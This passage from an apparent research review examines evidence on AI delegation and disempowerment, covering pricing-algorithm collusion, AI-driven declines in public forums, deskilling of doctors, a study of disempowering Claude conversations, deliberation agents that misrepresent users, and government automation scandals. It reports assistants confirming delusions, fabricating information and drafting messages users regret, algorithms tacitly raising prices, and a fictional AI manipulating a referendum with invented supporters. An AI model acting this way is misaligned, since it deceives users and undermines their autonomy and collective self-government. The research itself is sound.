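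|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 (not significant) | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 (borderline) | +8 percentage points |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. They think the algorithms needed that long to learn that a price cut wins no customers if the rival matches it at once. The data fit a gradual rise almost as well. The last margin estimate has an uncertainty range of about 0.4 to 7.4 cents, which includes the previous period's estimate. It also comes from few places, because both stations had adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and many of those had not reached a full year when the data ended.

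The evidence that the effect depends on universal adoption is stronger. In a later summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe a revised analysis that uses different signs of adoption. The average effect grew from 9% to about 15%, so it is sensitive to how adopters are identified, but the effect where every station adopts stayed at almost 40%. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), extends the result to markets with three stations.

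Better forecasts of costs and demand could also raise margins, but they should have helped stations without competitors too. If the software had failed to learn to compete, margins would have risen at once and then fallen. The data cannot rule out that neighbouring stations bought the same program, in which case the common supplier may have aligned their prices without the software learning independently at each station. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

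A trial that gave the software to one station in each town would have found no effect on margins, even though the software raised them by more than a third once every station had it. The way stations reacted to each other also changed before their margins clearly did, so someone who watched only margins would have noticed the problem months later.

### Rent-setting software in the United States

Researchers know which landlords of American apartments used which pricing program. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected adoption dates by hand from press releases, archived industry surveys and the social media profiles of management companies. They combined these dates with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software.

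In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used pricing software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than non-users in the same city and quality class. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments than non-users. The recession figures show that the software helps landlords follow the market down as well as up. The recovery figures are ambiguous, because landlords who coordinated their rents would also charge more and fill fewer apartments.

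To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled what renters are willing to pay and tested whether the data fit better if each landlord maximises its own profit or if all users of one program maximise their joint profit. Before the software company RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted better among users of the same program but not across the two programs. After the purchase, they found no statistically significant evidence that all the merged company's customers acted as one group, perhaps because the company kept the two programs separate for some time.

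The estimated cost of coordination was $25 per apartment per month in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim prepared in the same month as this estimate give $53, so the size of the effect is uncertain by about a factor of two. Both figures leave out whatever renters gained or lost from more responsive pricing, so neither measures the total effect on rents. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also leaves out those gains and losses. It estimated that landlords use RealPage's algorithms for nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings.

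The economists could not inspect the algorithms, and they state that they did not detect an act of coordination. Pooling information can raise prices even if nobody colludes. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate this effect from that of collusion.

The courts have not settled the matter either. Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022. American courts condemn plain price-fixing outright, but in less clear cases they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. The federal court in Tennessee chose the rule of reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so partly because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not delegated their pricing entirely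 to the algorithm. These gradual, separate and partial decisions made a conspiracy harder to prove. Chan and colleagues expect decisions of the same kind to let a collective harm build up unnoticed.

The court has since approved a settlement of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. It covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, states that the defendants deny wrongdoing and settled before the court decided who was right, but will change their business practices.

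RealPage also settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. The property manager Willow Bridge later did the same, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. The District of Columbia's case remains open, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date. Landlords were using such software by 2008, at least 14 years before the first of these lawsuits.

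Both studies concern markets, so their findings are hard to apply to politics. Competition protects customers only as long as sellers decide separately, whereas citizens are supposed to decide together. Pricing algorithms also have a numerical target and get feedback many times a day. A system that summarises public comments for a council has neither, and nobody records the quality of the council's debates that often. The studies show that delegated decisions can interact to produce a harm that no single user could have caused, but they provide little evidence about whether the same thing would happen in local government, or how fast.

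### Public questions and answers

The knowledge-collapse model predicts that people who get good private advice will contribute less to shared knowledge. This happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who estimated that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

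The comparison groups were similar websites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT then performed poorly. Without these comparisons, a general slump in online forums could have explained the fall in posting. Some Russian and Chinese programmers got round the restrictions, which would make the estimate too low, if anything. Users' ratings of new posts did not change, and both beginners and experienced members posted less, so ChatGPT was apparently replacing more than simple or repetitive questions.

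The decline has continued and is now much larger than it was after six months. By the end of 2025 programmers were posting only a few thousand questions a month, compared with around 200,000 at the site's peak in 2014. But researchers know less about how much of this larger decline AI caused. The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT, and no comparison group remains now that people almost everywhere can use a capable assistant.

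Kallel and El Louadi make the more basic objection that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. They also cite studies of workplaces where AI made staff more productive. They argue that the central mechanism of the knowledge-collapse model would fail outright if people systematically spent the time they save on new public contributions. Counts of posts cannot settle these questions, because they measure contributions to one website, not what programmers know.

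Moving to private chats could still affect collective decisions, even if each person knows as much as before. Deliberation needs people to give reasons where others can see them. When a programmer solves a problem with an assistant, nobody else can read the exchange, correct it or learn from it, so the community could deliberate less.

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker and more mixed. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) examined twelve language editions and found no fall in views, visitors, edits or editors after ChatGPT's release, although views and visitors grew more slowly in languages whose speakers could use it. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that edits and views fell more for popular new articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write than for articles that did not.

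In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views of Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the fall to AI answers in search engines and the move to social media, but had no comparison group. It found the fall only after improving its detection of bots, some of which it had been counting as people. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, because editors start out as readers, but a fall in views does not show that the number of editors has fallen.

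### Doctors who lose their AI assistant

Neither website's figures show whether individuals become less capable. A Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, came closer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after.

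Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the fall was not due to beginners who had never learned the skill. If AI caused the fall, it did so after a very short delay.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that had not introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The detection rate with AI over the same three months was about 25%, also below the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined and the AI made up only part of the loss, but a heavier workload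 or a healthier group of patients would produce the same pattern.

The study also did not test whether the doctors recovered. Three months of partial reliance on AI may have made them less attentive on days without it, and a few weeks of ordinary practice could reverse that. Following the same doctors after the AI was permanently withdrawn would show whether they had lost skill or just the habit of paying close attention.

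### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a person as disempowered in a situation if they believe false things about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill need not disempower someone. According to the paper, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off.

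Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrub, or press them to put economic needs before conservation. It might also write a public comment for them that misstates their position. The person could still have written an accurate comment, so by this definition people can be disempowered without losing any ability.

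Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three kinds of risk:

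- Reality distortion is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgement distortion is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- Action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

The ratings measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

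Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since few people go back to an assistant to report regret.

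At such low rates, though, the classifier's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but a classifier could meet that standard while confusing moderate with severe. The study also has no comparison group. People who ask an assistant whether to leave their partner might otherwise have asked someone else, such as a friend, and the study did not measure the results of doing so.

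To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than other conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky topics became more common, which explains some of the increase, but the rate also rose within those topics.

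The rise roughly coincides with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, since a better model makes fewer obvious errors for users to complain about, and other kinds of conversation then make up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

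Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, including those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs, often regret, that they had judged or acted against their own values. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour unintentionally, as happened with simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The researchers also used 360 artificial prompts to test a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. The model's scores neither encouraged disempowering answers much nor reliably discouraged them.

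None of this measures collective disempowerment. The study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person or a community over time. A community could lose power while all its members hold true beliefs and act on their values, if the institutions they address no longer depend on them. It could also govern itself well while a few thousand members receive very bad advice about their romantic relationships. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection between individual and collective disempowerment, that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while expressing values that are not the people's own, but their data do not test this argument.

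### AI agents that deliberate for people

Habermolt is a public website where software agents take part in deliberations on people's behalf. It had hosted 140 deliberations when its developers analysed it in 2026. An agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. Users often don't know that the deliberation took place.

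Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they worked from an interview about the topic. The average similarity within a deliberation was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means identical in meaning. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on other software wrote equally similar opinions. The developers suspect that the language models' biases shape the opinions when the agents lack information.

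This is indirect evidence of unfaithfulness. People who agree should have similar opinions anyway. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and users who choose to sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. A direct test would be to ask users to write their own opinion before seeing their agent's, then check whether the group would have reached the same result.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the agent's notes changes only its future opinions. Earlier opinions still count in the deliberations they were part of unless the user finds and edits each one, which becomes harder the more active the agent has been.

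The developers also compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a group statement. Its statements fitted the agents' profiles and opinions best but were vague, averaging about 2 out of 5 or less for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Language models did all the scoring, so the scores do not show whether any user would have endorsed the statements.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea under controlled conditions, in nearly 6,000 deliberations where agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person had told their agent to write at length, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral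 Large had the least. If such a system made real decisions, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could get a better model, would gain power over everyone else.

The researchers first had the agents draft a policy in words, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers then switched to budgets, because a fixed total forces a conflict. The quick agreement on wording may be another sign that agents drop what is distinctive about the people they represent.

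In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans tried three processes. They gave 7.6 out of 10 to taking part directly in a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent in their place, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. The researchers report that sending an agent recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. That figure appears to come from a questionnaire after each process. On the 10-point ratings, sending an agent recovered only a little over half of the gap.

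Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Some complained of having no agency, and one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Many worried about manipulation. They changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after sending an agent and by 15.4 after taking part themselves, so by delegating they lost only a little of the reflection that deliberation is supposed to bring.

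This result is less reassuring than it looks, because everyone else in the discussions was an AI agent rather than a citizen, and none of the budgets took effect. Each person also used the agent only once, while the researchers gave the process their full attention. On *Habermolt*, where users could leave their agents running for weeks, few ever corrected what the agents wrote.

### Which links have been observed

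The fear is that when people delegate decisions to algorithms, they will practice and share less, then lose skills and common knowledge, and finally lose self-government in a way that is hard to reverse.

Researchers have observed the beginning of this chain. Delegation is widespread in some markets, and people stopped contributing to Stack Overflow soon after they had an alternative. The German stations show that separate delegations can combine to produce an effect that none would have alone. The only measured delay, about a year, also comes from these stations and is based on a small number of places. The evidence that delegation leads to lost skill consists of one uncontrolled study of 19 doctors and the short experiments in which people did worse after losing AI help.

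No study has shown that a community knows less because its members post less, or that lost skill or knowledge has led a council, an electorate or an assembly to make worse decisions. This is partly because none of these studies measured self-government.

None of the researchers followed people or firms after they stopped using the software, so whether its effects persist is also untested. The RealPage settlement may offer a chance to find out. Landlords have agreed to change their practices, so economists could check whether rents in the affected buildings return to competitive levels, and how long that takes.

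## Government cases and how long the harm took to surface

Economists who study pricing software seldom learn how a company came to adopt it. Outsiders can learn more about how governments adopt such systems, because official inquiries can demand documents and question officials under oath. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined three systems that governments used to wrongly accuse thousands of people of owing them money: the Dutch childcare allowance system, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS.

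### The Dutch childcare allowance

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents paid the rest. In 2009 the office adopted an "all or nothing" rule, which required parents who had not paid their share in full to return the whole year's allowance. The office later applied the rule to administrative errors too, such as a missing signature. Parents on the lowest incomes got the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest repayment demands.

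Legislators had debated the law behind the allowance, but not this rule. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, explains how the rule came about. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the tax office had to work mechanically and that exceptions would interfere. Parliament considered such a clause but passed the law without one. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the office could judge each case on its merits and reclaim less, and called the strict reading merely "arguable". The office chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, also the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019.

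Software played a smaller part in the Dutch benefits scandal than many people think. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang claimed benefits using fake addresses, the government ordered tougher checks. A self-learning risk model used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect applications, which officials then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

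Officials did much of the damage without the model. They stopped allowances for whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare provider, in one case after investigators had found no evidence of fraud there. Senior officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were at fault, but had no data to support this. Between 2012 and 2019 the office also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. A random check in 2020 found that 94% of the labels checked were unjustified by that year's standards. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, so its report cannot show how much the model added to the harm.

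In late 2012, officials warned ministers against reclaiming every year's payments from one group of parents. The responsible minister wanted to collect only the missing contributions, but gave way after a court upheld full repayment. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the government treated their case as isolated.

It changed course in 2019, under pressure from members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) names Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt as leading campaigners for the families. By late December 2019, 280 parents in the Ombudsman's case had received compensation. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021, but many parents were still waiting for effective compensation three years later, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

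### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated search for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's income for a year (or another period of employment) from tax records, divided it equally among the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, averaging made it appear that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden that income while on benefits. Unless the person could explain the difference, sometimes with records from five years earlier, the system raised a debt.

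Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging people's income might be unlawful, because the law required officials to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. A memo to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved further work on it. By early March the proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015, and it went ahead without the legal change the lawyers had thought it needed.

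The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison.

The pilot was a further warning. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission into the scheme later concluded that 60% of the planned interventions could have been expected to raise debts that were probably inaccurate. The full scheme began anyway in July 2015. By January 2017 its faults were public knowledge, partly because a long-serving employee had gone to a journalist. The government paused the scheme to improve it, then resumed it after the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled, concluded that it complied with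 the law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, its second-ranking law officer, advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and promised refunds. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that year.

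It took longer to establish who had known that the system was unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million in the victims' class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Victims used these documents to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

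### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had previously erred in the opposite direction, overpaying claimants and missing fraud during the Great Recession at an estimated cost of $260 million, according to a state audit that Michigan Public (2011) reported. Its new system, MiDAS, dates from Governor Rick Snyder's administration. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud (FOX 17, 2016).

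From late 2013 to mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases from the same years. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) states that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The two rates come from different batches, so neither is an error rate for the whole system.

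Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding confirmed. This third figure is harder to interpret. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, which would make the system look worse than it was. But auditors found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many innocent people may have missed their chance to appeal.

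FOX 17 had been reporting on false accusations for about a year when the state auditor criticised the agency's notices in April 2016. In autumn 2015, the agency had said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. After the 93% figure came out, US congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every automated finding. The reviews concentrated on errors and notices, and revealed little about who had decided that a computer could accuse people of fraud or whether legislators had discussed it.

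### Comparing the delays

For the date of official admission, the table uses an advisory committee's finding of institutional bias in the Netherlands, the prime minister's apology in Australia and the state's own review in Michigan. Using other events would move these dates by a year or so.

| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of harm | 2009 to December 2019 | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
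| Early warning | Late 2012, from officials | Late 2014, from government lawyers | By 2015, from local television |
| Official admission | November 2019 | June 2020 | December 2016 |
| First remedy | December 2019 | 2020 | By May 2017 |
| From start to admission | About 10 years | About 5 years | About 3 years |
| People affected | 25,000 to 35,000 labelled malicious or negligent | About 433,000 | At least 20,000 wrongly accused |

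These delays were long mostly because governments were slow to accept that individual complaints had a common cause, and that the cause was their own rule. The people harmed knew much sooner, since a family that loses its allowance or receives a demand for thousands of dollars notices at once. In Australia, the first warning came before the launch.

This makes the cases poor examples of delayed harm, but they still suggest that such harm is hard to catch early. The victims had letters, case numbers and a right of appeal, yet the harm took three to ten years to surface. A town whose residents gradually stop arguing about the budget has no victim who could appeal. On the other hand, people on benefits have little political influence, and officials already suspected many of them of cheating. A loss that also affected wealthier and better-connected people might get attention sooner, even if it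 was harder to prove.

The courts may explain part of the difference between the countries. Dutch judges endorsed the "all or nothing" rule for a decade, which persuaded officials that they had no choice. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing tribunals' first-instance decisions on benefits when they raise important legal points, which would let people with the same problem find out that others had already won.

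### Injury to individuals and loss of collective power

Most of the harm in these cases fell on individuals, as debt, shame and, in Australia, suicides linked to the scheme. A community also loses some power over its own affairs if officials replace its legislators' rule with one the legislators never passed. Robodebt is the clearest example. Parliament had tied benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, but officials applied a test based on average earnings instead. They used this test on hundreds of thousands of people for over four years, including people who really had been overpaid, while the law stayed the same.

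But the government still controlled the software, which did what ministers and officials had asked of it. They wanted the savings, which they put at A$1.7 billion over five years for the whole package of welfare measures. Power had instead become concentrated among a few people, who belonged to the executive rather than to the coding elite that worries Chan and colleagues.

The Dutch case is less clear. Tax officials chose the strict rule, but elected politicians had refused the hardship clause and demanded a crackdown on fraud. A second parliamentary inquiry blamed MPs and the press for creating hype about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). To a large extent the Dutch were governing themselves, and in doing so they severely harmed a minority. More deliberation might have helped, but they had not handed this decision to a machine.

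Income averaging was easy to explain, since it only divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. Robodebt failed the publicity requirement because officials left the averaging out of the proposal and then withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman. Publishing the formula in 2015 would probably have exposed the problem. The Royal Commission recommended that governments make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

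Officials could have overridden all three systems, but their organisations discouraged it. Human review does little good if managers reward staff for agreeing with the accusation. The Australian whistleblower said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Throughout 2016 ministers heard about completed reviews and savings but not about staff concerns. In the Netherlands, two former ministers complained of a "layer of loam" that kept information in the tax office from reaching them. Dutch officials themselves labelled parents malicious, and nearly all of the labels failed the later check.

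Michigan offers a small example of software still limiting how officials could enforce the law a decade after its launch. Congress created new unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and some people claimed them with false documents. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that its MiDAS software could handle only certain kinds of fraud on these claims. Nobody had programmed it to let staff make findings about false statements on eligibility for the pandemic programme, or to impose the related penalties. The agency was answering a critical audit, though, and had an obvious interest in blaming old software. It could also have paid to change the software, which it was by then planning to replace.

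Democratic correction eventually worked, at least in part. In November 2019 the Dutch parliament forced the government to suspend compulsory recovery of debts from the affected parents. In Australia, the main facts were public by early 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years, until legal action and the Solicitor-General's advice ended it. A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. According to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, that government agreed, at least in principle, to all 56 recommendations.

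Some harm may persist after people receive refunds. *Accountability and justice*, a report from an Australian Senate inquiry in 2022, states that the scheme undermined many people's trust in government services and their willingness to engage with them. If so, a failure like this could make the next one harder to find, because officials learn about errors partly from complaints. The inquiry heard from people affected but did not measure trust before and after the scheme, so the size of any decline is unknown.

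### AI in regulations, consultations and ballot initiatives

All three systems applied rules to individual cases. People can also use AI earlier, when officials draft a regulation, the public comments on it, or citizens propose their own law. Three levels of evidence about these uses are easy to confuse. An announcement is evidence only that someone intends to use AI, while a document that AI helped write is evidence that someone did use it. Evidence of an effect on self-government would have to show that people deliberated less, or decided differently, than they would have without AI.

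If an agency drafts regulations with a language model, its lawyers might spend the time they save on the hardest policy choices, or they might approve the draft after a quick look. The finished text could be identical in both cases. Robodebt suggests checking whether the people who approve a text know which policy choices it makes. Cabinet members approved a proposal for Robodebt whose writers had left out the scheme's most important policy choice. A model could leave a similar choice unstated by accident. For example, it might copy a clause from older regulations that makes claimants prove their innocence, even though no official ever decided that they should.

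An auditor could therefore ask the officials who sign a regulation to list its policy choices and give their reason for each, since asking who typed the draft would reveal little. If the officials do worse on AI drafts than on comparable drafts by colleagues, AI has weakened their understanding of the rules they make, but if they do equally well, it has mostly saved them time typing.

Fake or mass-produced comments may lead officials to badly misjudge what the public wants. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, argue that legislators rely on letters and emails to learn which issues their constituents care about most. Opinion polls are harder to fake but are a weaker guide to this, since many respondents know little about the policy in question. A large volume of mail used to indicate strong feelings because writing took effort, but language models remove most of that effort.

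Kreps and Kriner also point out that a chatbot can help people deal with a bureaucracy or write to their representative. This can increase participation, but the resulting comments can look the same as fraudulent ones. If an agency receives 10,000 comments against a proposal, all fluent and no two alike, they could come from 10,000 residents, many of whom had never written to an official before, or from one company with a list of names. An agency is less exposed to this kind of fraud if it reads comments for their arguments instead of counting them, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who sends it. But if it stops counting, it loses a rough measure of how many people care.

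The flooding study by Schmitz and colleagues offers some evidence that people use AI to write to public offices. It does not show that AI-written comments have changed a regulation. Showing that would require tracing a particular consultation from the comments to the final regulation.

Ballot initiatives let citizens put a proposed law to a public vote, usually after collecting enough signatures. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will make initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, organising signature collection and tailoring messages to each voter. He has long studied direct democracy and sees initiatives as a safety valve that lets citizens act when their representatives do not respond. He fears that cheap campaigns will make initiatives a source of instability instead.

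He illustrates this with a fictional European country in 2029. An AI model with hidden backers detects public anxiety about immigration, drafts an initiative for mass deportation, gathers the signatures within days and fills online forums with invented supporters. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Every formal step is democratic, since citizens propose and approve the law, but the debate among real people that should come before the vote is missing.

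The scenario is plausible but is not evidence. Altman also cites real elections, including Slovakia's in 2023, when a fabricated recording of a candidate apparently discussing vote-rigging circulated days before the vote. He writes only that it may have swayed the result. He finds similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, which took place years before language models could write convincing campaign material. At least some of what worries him therefore does not depend on language models.

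Cheaper ballot initiatives could also help self-government. Collecting signatures takes money or a large organisation, which gives wealthy interests an advantage over a tenants' group. If AI lowered the cost for everyone, more groups could get a proposal onto the ballot. But voters who can study five proposals before an election cannot study fifty, and may vote based on slogans or an AI assistant's advice. Altman's preferred remedies include labels for AI-made content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest, but none of these would limit the number of questions on a ballot.

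### A sample of failures that came to light

These three cases are known only because someone discovered them, so they are not a representative sample. Scandals are likely to be worse than the average government system, which makes them weak evidence of how often automation goes wrong. They also leave out harm that nobody has yet connected to its cause. Suppose that some harms take three years to surface and others take thirty. Someone who looks back over 15 years of automation will find only the faster ones and conclude that harm surfaces within 15 years. Incident databases have the same gap. The delays of three to ten years in the table therefore don't show how long a slower harm could stay hidden.

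The systems were also hardly agentic by Chan and colleagues' standards. Robodebt and MiDAS affected people directly, but Robodebt followed a fixed formula and did no planning. The Dutch risk model learned from examples, which gave its designers less control over how it worked, but it only chose applications for officials to check. An agent that worked out its own way to recover overpayments might be harder to correct, because critics would have no single formula to challenge in court. It might also be easier to investigate if it kept a full record of its actions. These cases do not show which is more likely.

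Human officials can make the same mistakes, and in the Netherlands they made most of them. An internal memo from 2016 proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests by treating every parent who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without any check. This rule was a crude algorithm that officials could apply without a computer. Australian officials had also used income averaging before Robodebt, though only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

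Automation changed the scale of these reviews. Before Robodebt, officials had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files for each year of benefits, and could ask employers for information before deciding whether someone owed money. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. At about 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them, and many more people would have had the chance to notice that the sums were wrong.

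## Surveys of citizens and experts

Surveys can measure trust in government, which the Australian Senate inquiry into Robodebt did not measure, and whether people feel they have any control over the state. Two experiments from 2025 tested how descriptions of AI affect these attitudes. In a 2026 study, experts estimated how likely AI is to cause serious harm, including harm to self-government.

### Trust and control in the same experiment

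Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from principal-agent theory, a standard account of delegation. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor, who knows more about the work and whom the principal cannot fully observe. The agent may then do something the principal did not want, usually out of self-interest if the agent is human. In the theory, an AI system has no interests, but biased training data or a badly stated goal can still lead it to act against the principal's wishes.

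Wuttke and colleagues treat the public as the ultimate principal. They predicted that people would trust government less, feel less in control and want less AI once they became aware that nobody can assess how an AI system decides (assessability), that the state can no longer manage without it (dependency), or that citizens cannot effectively challenge its decisions (contestability).

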